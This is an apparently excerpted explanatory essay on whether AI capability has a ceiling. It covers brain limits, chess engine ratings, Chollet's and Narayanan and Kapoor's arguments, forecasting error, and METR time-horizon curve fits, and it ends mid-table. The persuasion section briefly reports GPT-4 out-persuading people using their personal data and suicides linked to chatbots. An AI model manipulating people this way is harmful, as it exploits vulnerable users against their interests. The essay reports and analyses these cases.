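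The airspeed record is a problem for both sides. People who expect AI to level off can point out that a new type of engine did not always come along, and that the record has stood for half a century. Those who expect AI to keep improving can reply that by the time the record was set, aircraft had reached about 94 times the speed of Bolt's record run.

### What limits a brain

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which restricts the size of the brain at birth. But a larger skull would not remove the other limits. *Evolution of the human brain* describes a model by Hofman of what would happen if primate brains grew and kept their present design:

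- At about 3,575 cm³, the parts of the brain outside the cortex reach their maximum volume. (The cortex is the folded outer layer that does much of our thinking.) Larger brains become less and less efficient. This is about 2.6 times the size of an average human brain.
- At about 8,750 cm³, the cortex and its wiring would fill the whole brain and leave no room for anything else.

On this model, modern humans have about two-thirds of the maximum processing power, so the best possible brain of our type would have only about 50% more than ours. But the estimate assumes that the brain's design stays the same. *Biology, geometry and information* notes that birds have much smaller and lighter brains with a different structure, yet can have intelligence comparable to that of mammals. A size limit for one type of brain is therefore not a limit on intelligence in general.

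Brains also need a lot of energy. According to *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing*, the human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* estimates that the cortex's energy use grows as its volume to the power of 0.85, so doubling the volume takes about 80% more energy. The energy used per neuron also rises, by roughly 4 to 13%, because neurons are more thinly spread in larger brains.

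The same paper explains that faster signals need more space. In the cortex, a signal's speed is proportional to the square root of the thickness of the fibre that carries it. Doubling the speed therefore requires a fibre four times as thick, with sixteen times the cross-section, so only a sixteenth as many fibres fit into the same bundle. White matter, the brain's insulated long-distance fibres, already makes up about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*.

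### Which of these limits computers share

Computers need power, cooling and wiring, so most of the brain's limits have a counterpart in computers. But the quantities differ enormously, and a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or get its energy from food.

| Limit | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Must fit in a skull | Can fill a building, or several linked buildings |
| Power | About 20 watts | 100 megawatts or more for a large data centre |
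| Heat | Blood carries it away | Fans or liquid carry it away, which limits how densely chips can sit |
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres per second | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Wiring | Packed in three dimensions | Mostly flat layers on each chip |

A 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power as the brain, and its signals travel about two million times as fast. But communication delay can be a greater problem for the data centre, because its processors work so quickly. A signal crosses 15 cm of brain in about 1.5 milliseconds, not much longer than a single nerve impulse lasts. A signal in optical fibre crosses a 200-metre building in a microsecond, but a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 3,000 cycles in that time. Programmers therefore have to divide the work so that distant chips don't spend most of their time waiting for each other.

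These constraints are real, and they limit what a computer of a given size and design can do. But they give no reason to expect that limit to be at the level of a 20-watt brain. They also don't show how much intelligence a computer would gain from using more power than a brain does.

### Chess engines passed humans without slowing down

Chess programs have a long enough record to show what happened as machines approached the best human performance. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning a match doesn't prove that Deep Blue had a higher rating. It estimates that programs overtook the best human players in 2006, based on ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against each other.

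| Date | Leading engine on the SSDF list | Rating | Highest human rating up to then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 2851 (Kasparov) |
| May 2022 | Leela Chess Zero | 3591 | 2882 (Carlsen) |
| December 2022 | Leela Chess Zero | 3575 | 2882 (Carlsen) |

Chess engines kept improving at a fairly steady rate past Kasparov's level, where progress should have slowed if the limits on human players also applied to engines. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the top engine rating on the Swedish list rose roughly in a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The main irregularity was a jump in 2008, when a new version of Rybka took the lead and the testers also introduced faster computers. The average program gained about 120 points at that time.

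Progress slowed later, when the best engines were already rated hundreds of points above any human. The leading rating rose by about 43 points a year between 2006 and May 2022, when *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) put Leela Chess Zero at the top. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), Stockfish 15 had 3574 points, the same as Stockfish 13, and Stockfish 14 had 17 fewer. Leela's lower rating in December doesn't necessarily mean it got worse, because the drop was smaller than the margin of error on its May rating, which came from only 280 games.

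### How far ahead are the engines?

Magnus Carlsen led the human rankings on 1 May 2026 with 2840 points, according to Chess.com's *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project, rated Stockfish 18 at 3827 that August in games with varied starting positions, as Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)*, reported. Taken at face value, the gap is 987 points. The Elo formula then gives Carlsen's expected score per game:

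1 / (1 + 10^(987/400)) ≈ 0.0034

If a win is worth one point and a draw half a point, he would score about one point in 294 games, for example by drawing two and losing the other 292.

But Elo ratings are meaningful only within a group of players who play each other, and the engines on these lists play other engines, so the gap shouldn't be taken at face value. Ratings also depend heavily on the list, as two more ratings from CCRL (2026) show, one for blitz (fast chess) and one for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row.

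| Rating list | Engine | Rating | Carlsen's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF, December 2022 | Stockfish 15 | 3574 | 1.4% |
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 0.4% |
| CCRL varied positions, August 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3827 | 0.3% |
| CCRL Fischer random, February 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 4103 | 0.07% |

The last two rows give ratings for the same version of the same program, but the ratings differ by 276 points. The rise from 3574 to 3827 therefore can't show how much engines have improved since 2022. Such comparisons are tempting because press articles give a single rating without naming the list it comes from. *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* (Jacobs), for example, gives 3653.

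The Stockfish developers write that rating their program on the human scale has become "an almost impossible task". A human would need at least a handful of wins and draws against it, which could take hundreds or thousands of games. Engines are clearly far better than people at chess, but the size of their lead in rating points is largely a guess.

### How draws flatten a rating

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. As engines approach perfect play, they draw more of their games, which narrows the gaps between their ratings. If an engine never loses to a rival but draws a share d of their games, its average score is 1 − d/2, which limits how far its rating can rise above the rival's.

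| Share of games drawn | Score of the engine that never loses | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 98% | 51% | 7 points |

Real matches show the same effect. Schröder, who tests and writes chess engines, played Stockfish 18 against Stockfish 15 in 3,000 fast games (*Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*). The newer version won 916, lost 142 and drew 1,942. Its score of 62.9% corresponds to a lead of about 92 points. But it won more than six times as many games as it lost, and if we ignore the draws, the match implies a lead of about 324 points.

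So Stockfish kept improving after the Swedish ratings flattened. Slower games would probably have produced a smaller lead, because the Stockfish developers report that draws between top engines approach 100% at longer time limits. They say that starting from positions that clearly favour one side can greatly reduce draws and widen the rating gaps. But even with such openings, SCCT (2026), a tester's list, put Stockfish 18 only three points above Stockfish 17 in February 2026, with a margin of error of five points for each.

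Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no player will ever exceed a rating of about 4000. He reasons that a good enough player can always get a draw, so greater ability eventually stops producing wins. This is a sound argument that ratings have a ceiling in ordinary chess, but he gives no calculation for the figure of 4000. One reader estimated the ceiling at about 3800 by extrapolating the rising share of draws. Neither number means much unless it refers to a specific rating list, and CCRL already rates Stockfish above 4000 in Fischer random chess.

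Chess engines' ratings can flatten because the Elo scale counts only results, or because an engine that already plays almost perfectly has few mistakes left to remove. Neither explanation involves a limit on how intelligent machines can be, so Howey's observation that engines' improvement slowed somewhere above 3,500 points is mostly evidence about chess.

### Could machines have a higher ceiling of their own?

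The best reply from someone who expects AI to level off is Howey's argument that machines have their own ceiling at some multiple of ours. Aircraft and chess engines both fit this description, since they overtook people and then their progress slowed or stopped.

It is hard to say what multiple of human ability machines will reach. Aircraft speeds leveled off at about 94 times a sprinter's speed, while running robots have so far reached about 1.1 times. In chess, the multiple depends on the unit: it is 1.35 in Elo points but more than 290 in odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so "some multiple of ours" could mean a slightly better scientist or something that no group of scientists could match.

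A more specific argument puts the ceiling close to human level. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from late 2023, says that chess has misled people. Its rules are simple and nothing on the board is hidden, so engines can always improve by calculating more. In most work, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. A physics student might reach the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks, but another 180 wouldn't take her far beyond it. The essay therefore predicts that AI will start to level off around human performance on many tasks, once it has learned what people know.

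This is a good reason to doubt that more reading alone will take AI far past us. It is a weaker argument against a system that makes its own discoveries, as the student would have to do after her 20 textbooks. The essay accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task. It mainly argues that no AI will be able to take over the world, partly because real-world trial and error is slow. A machine that only reached the limit of current knowledge in every field would still know far more than any one person, though the essay expects many specialised systems instead.

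Diminishing returns to computing power could also keep the multiple low, even if machines have millions of times the brain's energy. A five-million-fold increase is only about 22 doublings. In tests of Stockfish 9 at rebel13.nl, each doubling of thinking time added fewer rating points as games got longer. If general reasoning behaved like this, 22 doublings might produce a fairly modest improvement. But the chess result is not conclusive, because draws reduce the rating gain from better play, and most scientific problems have no equivalent of a draw.

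Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that a good engineer could have calculated where ramjets would reach their limit. No one can yet do the same calculation for AI, because researchers don't fully understand why larger models perform better or when that will stop.

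## Do the tasks themselves limit how good any intelligence can be?

Nobody can yet calculate where AI as a whole will stop improving, but the limits of some individual tasks are easy to calculate. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,024 and a player has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining numbers, so no player can be sure of finding the answer in fewer than ten questions. A child who has learned to halve the range each time already plays perfectly, so a far more intelligent machine would still need ten questions to be sure of the answer.

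The strongest case for levelling off is that the tasks themselves limit performance, since this argument doesn't depend on an analogy with athletes. If the tasks that matter have a best possible result and people are already close to it, AI can't go far beyond us at those tasks, however it works. As with other ceilings, it is much easier to show that a best result exists than that people are close to it.

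### Chollet's round ball

The AI researcher François Chollet has made the most general version of this claim. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so that machines can be compared with each other and with people. By this measure, a student who masters a new game in 10 rounds is more intelligent than one who needs 1,000, even if they end up playing equally well.

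In March 2026 posts, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in a July 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Chollet argued that such efficiency has a maximum. He writes that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". It converts experience into skill, and a given amount of experience contains only so much information. He therefore rejects the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He compares adding intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it. In the guessing game, a player who needs 12 questions can save at most two by playing better.

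Chollet grants that even smart individuals fall a little short of the maximum possible intelligence, and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he doesn't count these advantages as intelligence, and he thinks people can get most of them from external tools.

The posts Smith quotes include no measurement of how round the ball already is, and it's hard to see how anyone could make one. According to Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the theoretical optimum is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer can carry this out in full, so we can't compare a person's results with the perfect learner's.

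Towell also objects that the best way to learn depends on the problems being solved. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. A human mind could be nearly ideal for the problems our ancestors faced but bad at others. This objection is weak by itself, because most of the problems in that average have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them.

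His argument about memory is better. People can consider only about seven things at once, so someone who records 500 variables in a notebook still has to think about them a few at a time. Seven variables form 21 pairs, while 500 form 124,750, and some patterns appear only when many variables are considered together. If that's right, notebooks and databases don't give people everything that a larger working memory would.

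### Errors that no forecaster can avoid

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the limit to the world rather than to learning. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like it. Many other tasks have a high irreducible error, which is the error that even the best predictor would make because the outcome is partly random or the data are insufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor believe human performance on such tasks is "essentially near that limit".

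A forecasting example shows how this works. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second term. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

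| Forecast | Unavoidable error | Avoidable error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who forecasts 60% is off by ten percentage points, yet a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, would improve on that person's expected score by less than 5%. Luck also hides the difference, because the person who said 60% gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The two would have to forecast about 340 independent events of this kind before the better forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error.

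But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose somebody finds a clue that splits these events into two equal groups, one where events happen 95% of the time and one where they happen 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but the best possible score drops from 0.21 to about 0.15. The improvement comes from noticing something new rather than reasoning better from the old data. New data can therefore make it possible to avoid errors that are unavoidable today, and an AI that reads far more than any person might find clues that people have missed.

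### A human plateau may not be the limit

For many real tasks we don't know the true probabilities, so we can't calculate the irreducible error. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, warns against estimating it from the point at which the best experts stop improving. Its example is predicting protein structures, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, reached about 90%.

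A protein is a chain that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape depends on how its many parts affect one another. Towell says scientists had worked for decades on predicting that shape, using supercomputers and everything molecular biology could offer. The experts had stopped improving well short of the limit set by the task itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that a protein's shape is mostly determined by its chemistry, while an election depends on choices that voters haven't made yet. AlphaFold still shows that a long plateau among experts is poor evidence of a limit, though it doesn't show that elections are predictable.

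Defenders of Chollet could also reply that AlphaFold is one of those external tools, because people built it and trained it on structures that experimenters had worked out. But if every AI counts as a human tool, then people with tools will stay near the maximum no matter what AI achieves, and the claim can't be wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the same objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that AI isn't usefully more intelligent than people working with AI. To test whether people are near a limit, we have to compare AI with people working without it.

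### Why better measurements buy so little in a chaotic system

Some systems are hard to predict even though nothing in them is random. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error about the future. Suppose the error doubles every d days. If the initial error is δ and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

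Better measurement extends a forecast only logarithmically. Measuring a thousand times more precisely shrinks δ by the same factor, but the forecast lasts only about ten doubling times longer, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. This table assumes that errors double every two days, so the gain is about 20 days.

| Initial error, as a share of the largest useful error | Length of useful forecast |
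|---|---|
| One thousandth | 20 days |
| One millionth | 40 days |
| One billionth | 60 days |

Extending a forecast from 20 days to 40 takes instruments a thousand times better, and extending it to 60 takes another thousandfold improvement. The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and there may be a date beyond which no improvement helps.

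Intelligence doesn't appear in the formula. A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments or a better model, but couldn't work out the missing decimal places by thinking. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, similarly argues that in complex systems a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts".

This limits predictions of particular events far ahead, but many useful goals don't need them. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. People can also control systems that they can't predict. Some fighter jets are so unstable that no pilot could fly them unaided, so computers keep them level by making small corrections many times a second. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly hoped to predict the stable parts of the weather and control the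 rest.

### Problems that take too much computing

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. It involves neither chance nor measurement error, but the number of possible routes grows extremely fast. Ten cities allow 181,440 routes, and 20 allow about 61 quadrillion. Good algorithms avoid checking every route, but even the best known methods that guarantee the shortest one take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities in the worst case. If each extra city doubles the work, then by the same arithmetic as for chaos, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more cities.

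Several writers have concluded that AI will run into the same wall as people. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen sets out their reasoning step by step in *Complexity no Bar to AI*:

1. Most problems that an intelligent agent has to solve are hard in this sense.
2. Nobody can solve hard problems except when they are small.
3. The most capable agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the rest.
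4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern thinks every step is doubtful or false. The hardness results apply to methods that guarantee an exact answer in the worst case, and people rarely need that guarantee in practice. Researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

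The theory also leaves out how fast a particular machine runs. It describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, which doesn't help predict which of two agents will finish first. If both face the same growth in difficulty but one works a million times faster, it may finish in a minute what takes the other two years.

A small advantage can bring a large reward. If a delivery company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $96 million, better planning that cuts its costs by 1% raises its profit by 24%. Or suppose a market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the earlier event with a 70% chance happens. Forecasts of 70% and 60% have almost the same expected Brier scores, 0.21 and 0.22, but a trader who knows the true probability earns an average of 17% on each purchase.

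Small advantages also add up over time. Someone who wins 55% of individual contests will win a best-of-101 series about 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 series more than 99.9% of the time. These figures assume the contests are independent. Real decisions often aren't, but a lead in one usually helps in the next.

Gwern's replies refute the argument from hardness. They are weaker against Chollet's argument, and the world tour even supports it. On a 1,000-kilometre route, 0.0474% is less than half a kilometre, so a superintelligence could gain almost nothing by solving this problem better. A delivery company that wants to save another 1% has to find it elsewhere, perhaps by predicting traffic and demand, where irreducible error matters again.

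### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Most other claims about the limits of intelligence come without predictions.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises results from the Forecasting Research Institute showing that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public. They still trail "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good track records, by about 20%. That gap is about a year of progress at recent rates, and the institute's straight-line projection is that the models will catch up by mid-2027.

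This is not yet a sign that the prediction is failing, though *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats it as one. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, so it could outperform the general public and even match trained forecasters without proving them wrong. The prediction will have been right if the models quickly match the superforecasters and then stop improving. If they keep improving at the same pace past that point, many of the superforecasters' errors were avoidable.

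We can't predict from scores alone which of these will happen. If a team had an average Brier score of 0.10, all of its error would be unavoidable if every event had a true probability of about 11% or 89% and the team always forecast that probability. With the same score, nearly all of its error would be avoidable if available clues could have settled most of the questions. As with race times, we also can't trust a straight line far past the present data.

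### Persuasion and mathematics

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary people are close to the limit of persuasion, but it is a weak test of the prediction because people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier experiments on these grounds, including one in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

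The reply also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. These cases are a serious reason to worry about AI's influence on vulnerable people, but they include no comparison with human persuaders, so we can't use them to judge whether AI is more persuasive.

In research mathematics, AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. In his July essay, Smith reports that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can be reversed by another. Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help understand the result. Smith adds that AI had settled an important question in quantum cryptography around the same time, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

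Reports like these overrepresent successes, since few people announce that a model failed to solve a problem. But one success is enough to show that mathematicians had not reached the limit on that problem, and the Jacobian conjecture was too famous for neglect to explain why it stood so long.

Mathematics is a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on chance, so irreducible error gives no reason to expect a low ceiling there. These results are also compatible with Chollet's view. A machine might find a counterexample because it learns more from each failed attempt, or because it can make a million attempts. Chollet would count only the first as greater intelligence.

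Smith had suggested a similar split between tasks a year earlier. He thought AI might become better than Tao at mathematics but never much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a place for lunch, because there may be little room to improve on a sensible choice.

### Gains that don't need a cleverer machine

Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously and thinks individual human intelligence may already have reached diminishing returns. But he still expects large gains from AI, for three reasons.

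AI's simplest advantage over humans is that it can be copied. The number of human thinkers depends on the birth rate, which is falling, whereas a company can run more AI agents by building more data centres. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) similarly argues, in reply to an essay by Chollet, that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than ours. Gwern adds that training a champion Go player takes more than 15 years, while a trained Go program can simply be copied to another computer.

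Copies help much more with many problems than with one. Suppose each copy's forecast has a random error of about 10 percentage points, plus a 5-point error that all the copies share because they had the same training. The avoidable part of a single copy's expected Brier score is 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.0125. Averaging 100 copies reduces it to 0.0026, but even averaging a million can't reduce it below 0.0025. But 100 copies can answer 100 different questions in the time one copy takes to answer one.

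Smith's next reason is that some knowledge isn't held by any single person. The German company Zeiss makes very smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because it depends on countless small tricks known by different employees. An AI with sensors throughout a factory might collect such tricks, suggest small changes and test them much faster than people can. It would need to process a lot of data quickly but wouldn't need to be a genius.

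He also suspects that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", are too complicated for people to understand or explain but not too chaotic for a machine to use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that explain human language and made little progress, yet language models now write fluently. If parts of economics or the behaviour of plasmas work the same way, some errors that seem irreducible to people could be reduced.

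This would also undermine Chollet's claim that external tools can give people most of the benefits. Scientists on a team have to explain a pattern to share it, so they can't share one that nobody can explain.

So far this is mostly a hopeful guess. We know from language that at least one cloud law exists, but we don't know how common they are. Smith agreed in the comments on Noahpinion that the whole post was speculative. Copying needs the fewest assumptions, because we already know software can be copied. But the copies would still sometimes have to wait for physical experiments. As Kevin Kelly writes in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an experiment on living cells can't run faster than the cells do, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider.

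### What if intelligence isn't one quantity?

Chollet's ball has a single property, its roundness, but Kelly denies that intelligence is a single quantity. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

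His objection weakens the idea that AI could rise far above us on a single scale of intelligence, since it's unclear what that scale would measure. But it equally weakens the claim that people are near the top. If there is no single scale, people can't be near the top of it, and a limit on one ability tells us little about the others.

Kelly doesn't fully accept this consequence. He argues that every dimension of intelligence must be finite, because temperature, space and other physical quantities are finite, and then asks what evidence we have "that the limit is not us". Physicists don't know whether space is finite. Even if every ability has a limit, that limit may be far above human ability. It clearly is for memory, as Kelly's example of Google shows.

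The objection also doesn't rule out a machine that is smarter than people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that its readers are smarter than a mouse, even though intelligence has many dimensions. We can compare two minds without a single scale if one is at least as good at everything that matters and better at some of it. Kelly doubts that any one machine will manage this, because engineering involves trade-offs and no single machine today beats an average person at every physical task. That is a prediction about what engineers can build, which a ceiling on intelligence would neither confirm nor refute.

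## Do AI's own measurements show a ceiling?

If AI is approaching a ceiling, its measured progress should eventually slow down, but this is hard to check. An S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it has covered a good part of the distance to its ceiling. A test score can also flatten while AI is still improving, because the test has no harder questions left.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

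Dividing a logistic curve by the exponential it starts from gives a simple result:

logistic ÷ exponential = 1 − A/K

A is the level reached so far and K is the ceiling, so the two curves differ by A/K, the share of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached.

| S-curve, as a share of its ceiling | Exponential at the same date | S-curve divided by exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 0.90 |
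| 25% | 33.3% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 900% | 0.10 |

A 10% difference is invisible if the measurements are noisy. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and publishes their time horizons. METR (2026) puts the error in those horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, so the result for a single AI model might not reveal the bend until the curve had reached half of its ceiling. Comparisons between AI models are somewhat more accurate, because they all attempt the same tasks. An S-curve that starts out doubling every four months takes about a year to get from 10% to 50% of its ceiling. The lack of a visible slowdown today is therefore compatible with a ceiling only a few years away.

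### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method has five steps:

1. Collect tasks with a clear right answer, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to just under 30 hours.
2. Time skilled people on each task and average the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.
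3. Let an AI model attempt each task several times, and have a program mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.
5. Plot the horizons against the AI models' release dates.

The curve in step 4 is also S-shaped, but it only describes how one AI model does worse on longer tasks, so it has no bearing on whether progress will level off.

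An AI model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

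METR's first study, in 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months. METR considered fitting an S-curve to the trend but decided against it because it saw no slowdown. Without a slowdown, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### The ceiling that one team fitted

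*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The chosen curve has the smallest average squared error, measured in minutes. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

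The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but we can work out an upper limit from the curve's errors. The average squared error was 27.37, a typical miss of about five minutes. Over 15 models the squared errors add up to about 411, so the curve can't miss any single model by more than about 20 minutes. When GPT-5 was released, the curve was therefore at most 157 minutes, 20 minutes above GPT-5's measured result. The inflection came two months earlier, when the curve was lower. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so the ceiling must be below 314 minutes, about five and a quarter hours.

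Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had few data points, tested their S-curve on the same data they used to fit it, and gave it more parameters than METR's exponential. The S-curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's, but they warn that the comparison is unfair, because METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead of the horizon itself. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say that data alone can't rule out either.

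Fitting the curve to minutes instead of logarithms gives far more weight to long horizons. If the curve misses a four-minute horizon by half, that adds 4 to the squared error, while missing GPT-5's horizon by a tenth adds 188. The first five years of data therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, which depends on a handful of AI models released since late 2024. With three parameters and so few influential points, a slightly low score for the last one or two models is enough to create a ceiling.

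### What later AI models did to it

METR had already published a higher result when the paper came out. In December 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is close to the highest ceiling the fit allows, though the estimate's 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

Results after January 2026 come from METR's new set of tasks, so comparing them with the ceiling requires an adjustment. METR (2026) reported that switching to the new tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about eight hours.

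| AI model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon | Highest possible fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 14 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 8 h (adjusted) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | about 8 h (adjusted) |

METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date. Its result falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, which makes it less decisive. The Mythos result is at least twice the adjusted ceiling, but METR published it with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Together, the later results still make a ceiling of a few hours unlikely, but they aren't evidence for or against a higher one.

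Ge and colleagues also fitted a curve that multiplies two S-curves. One represents the basic abilities of language models, and the other represents reasoning, which means training models to work through a problem at length before answering. The first S-curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was forecast to pass its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. A few months of later data are not enough to judge the forecast.

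Several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential for a long time. Ge and colleagues prove this for S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, and show that the product levels off only after the last inflection. So evidence that one technique has levelled off, as propellers did in aircraft, doesn't show that AI as a whole has. But under their formula, once half of the techniques have levelled off, the product should grow at about half its original rate. The doubling time METR measures has become shorter instead. If AI's progress is a series of S-curves, growth from new ones has so far more than offset the slowing of old ones.

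### Four curves through the same data

In a more careful analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated task difficulty and the AI models' ability together, then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One was a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially. Two others could accelerate, and the fourth was an S-curve. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so the data again couldn't show which shape was right.

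| Shape of growth in ability | When AI completes month-long tasks half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | – |

A METR researcher replied that a straight line or slightly faster growth would probably best fit the data going back to 2019. Moss added the older data, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. So the failure of one fitted ceiling does not establish exponential growth. Moss's S-curve still described the past reasonably well, but the data were too weak to show where it would flatten.

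### How far to trust the horizons

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error in its method. A term in the calculation had made the success curves too shallow, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest AI models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

Other sources of uncertainty are larger, and METR listed their likely effects on the 50% horizon:

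| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect |
|---|---|
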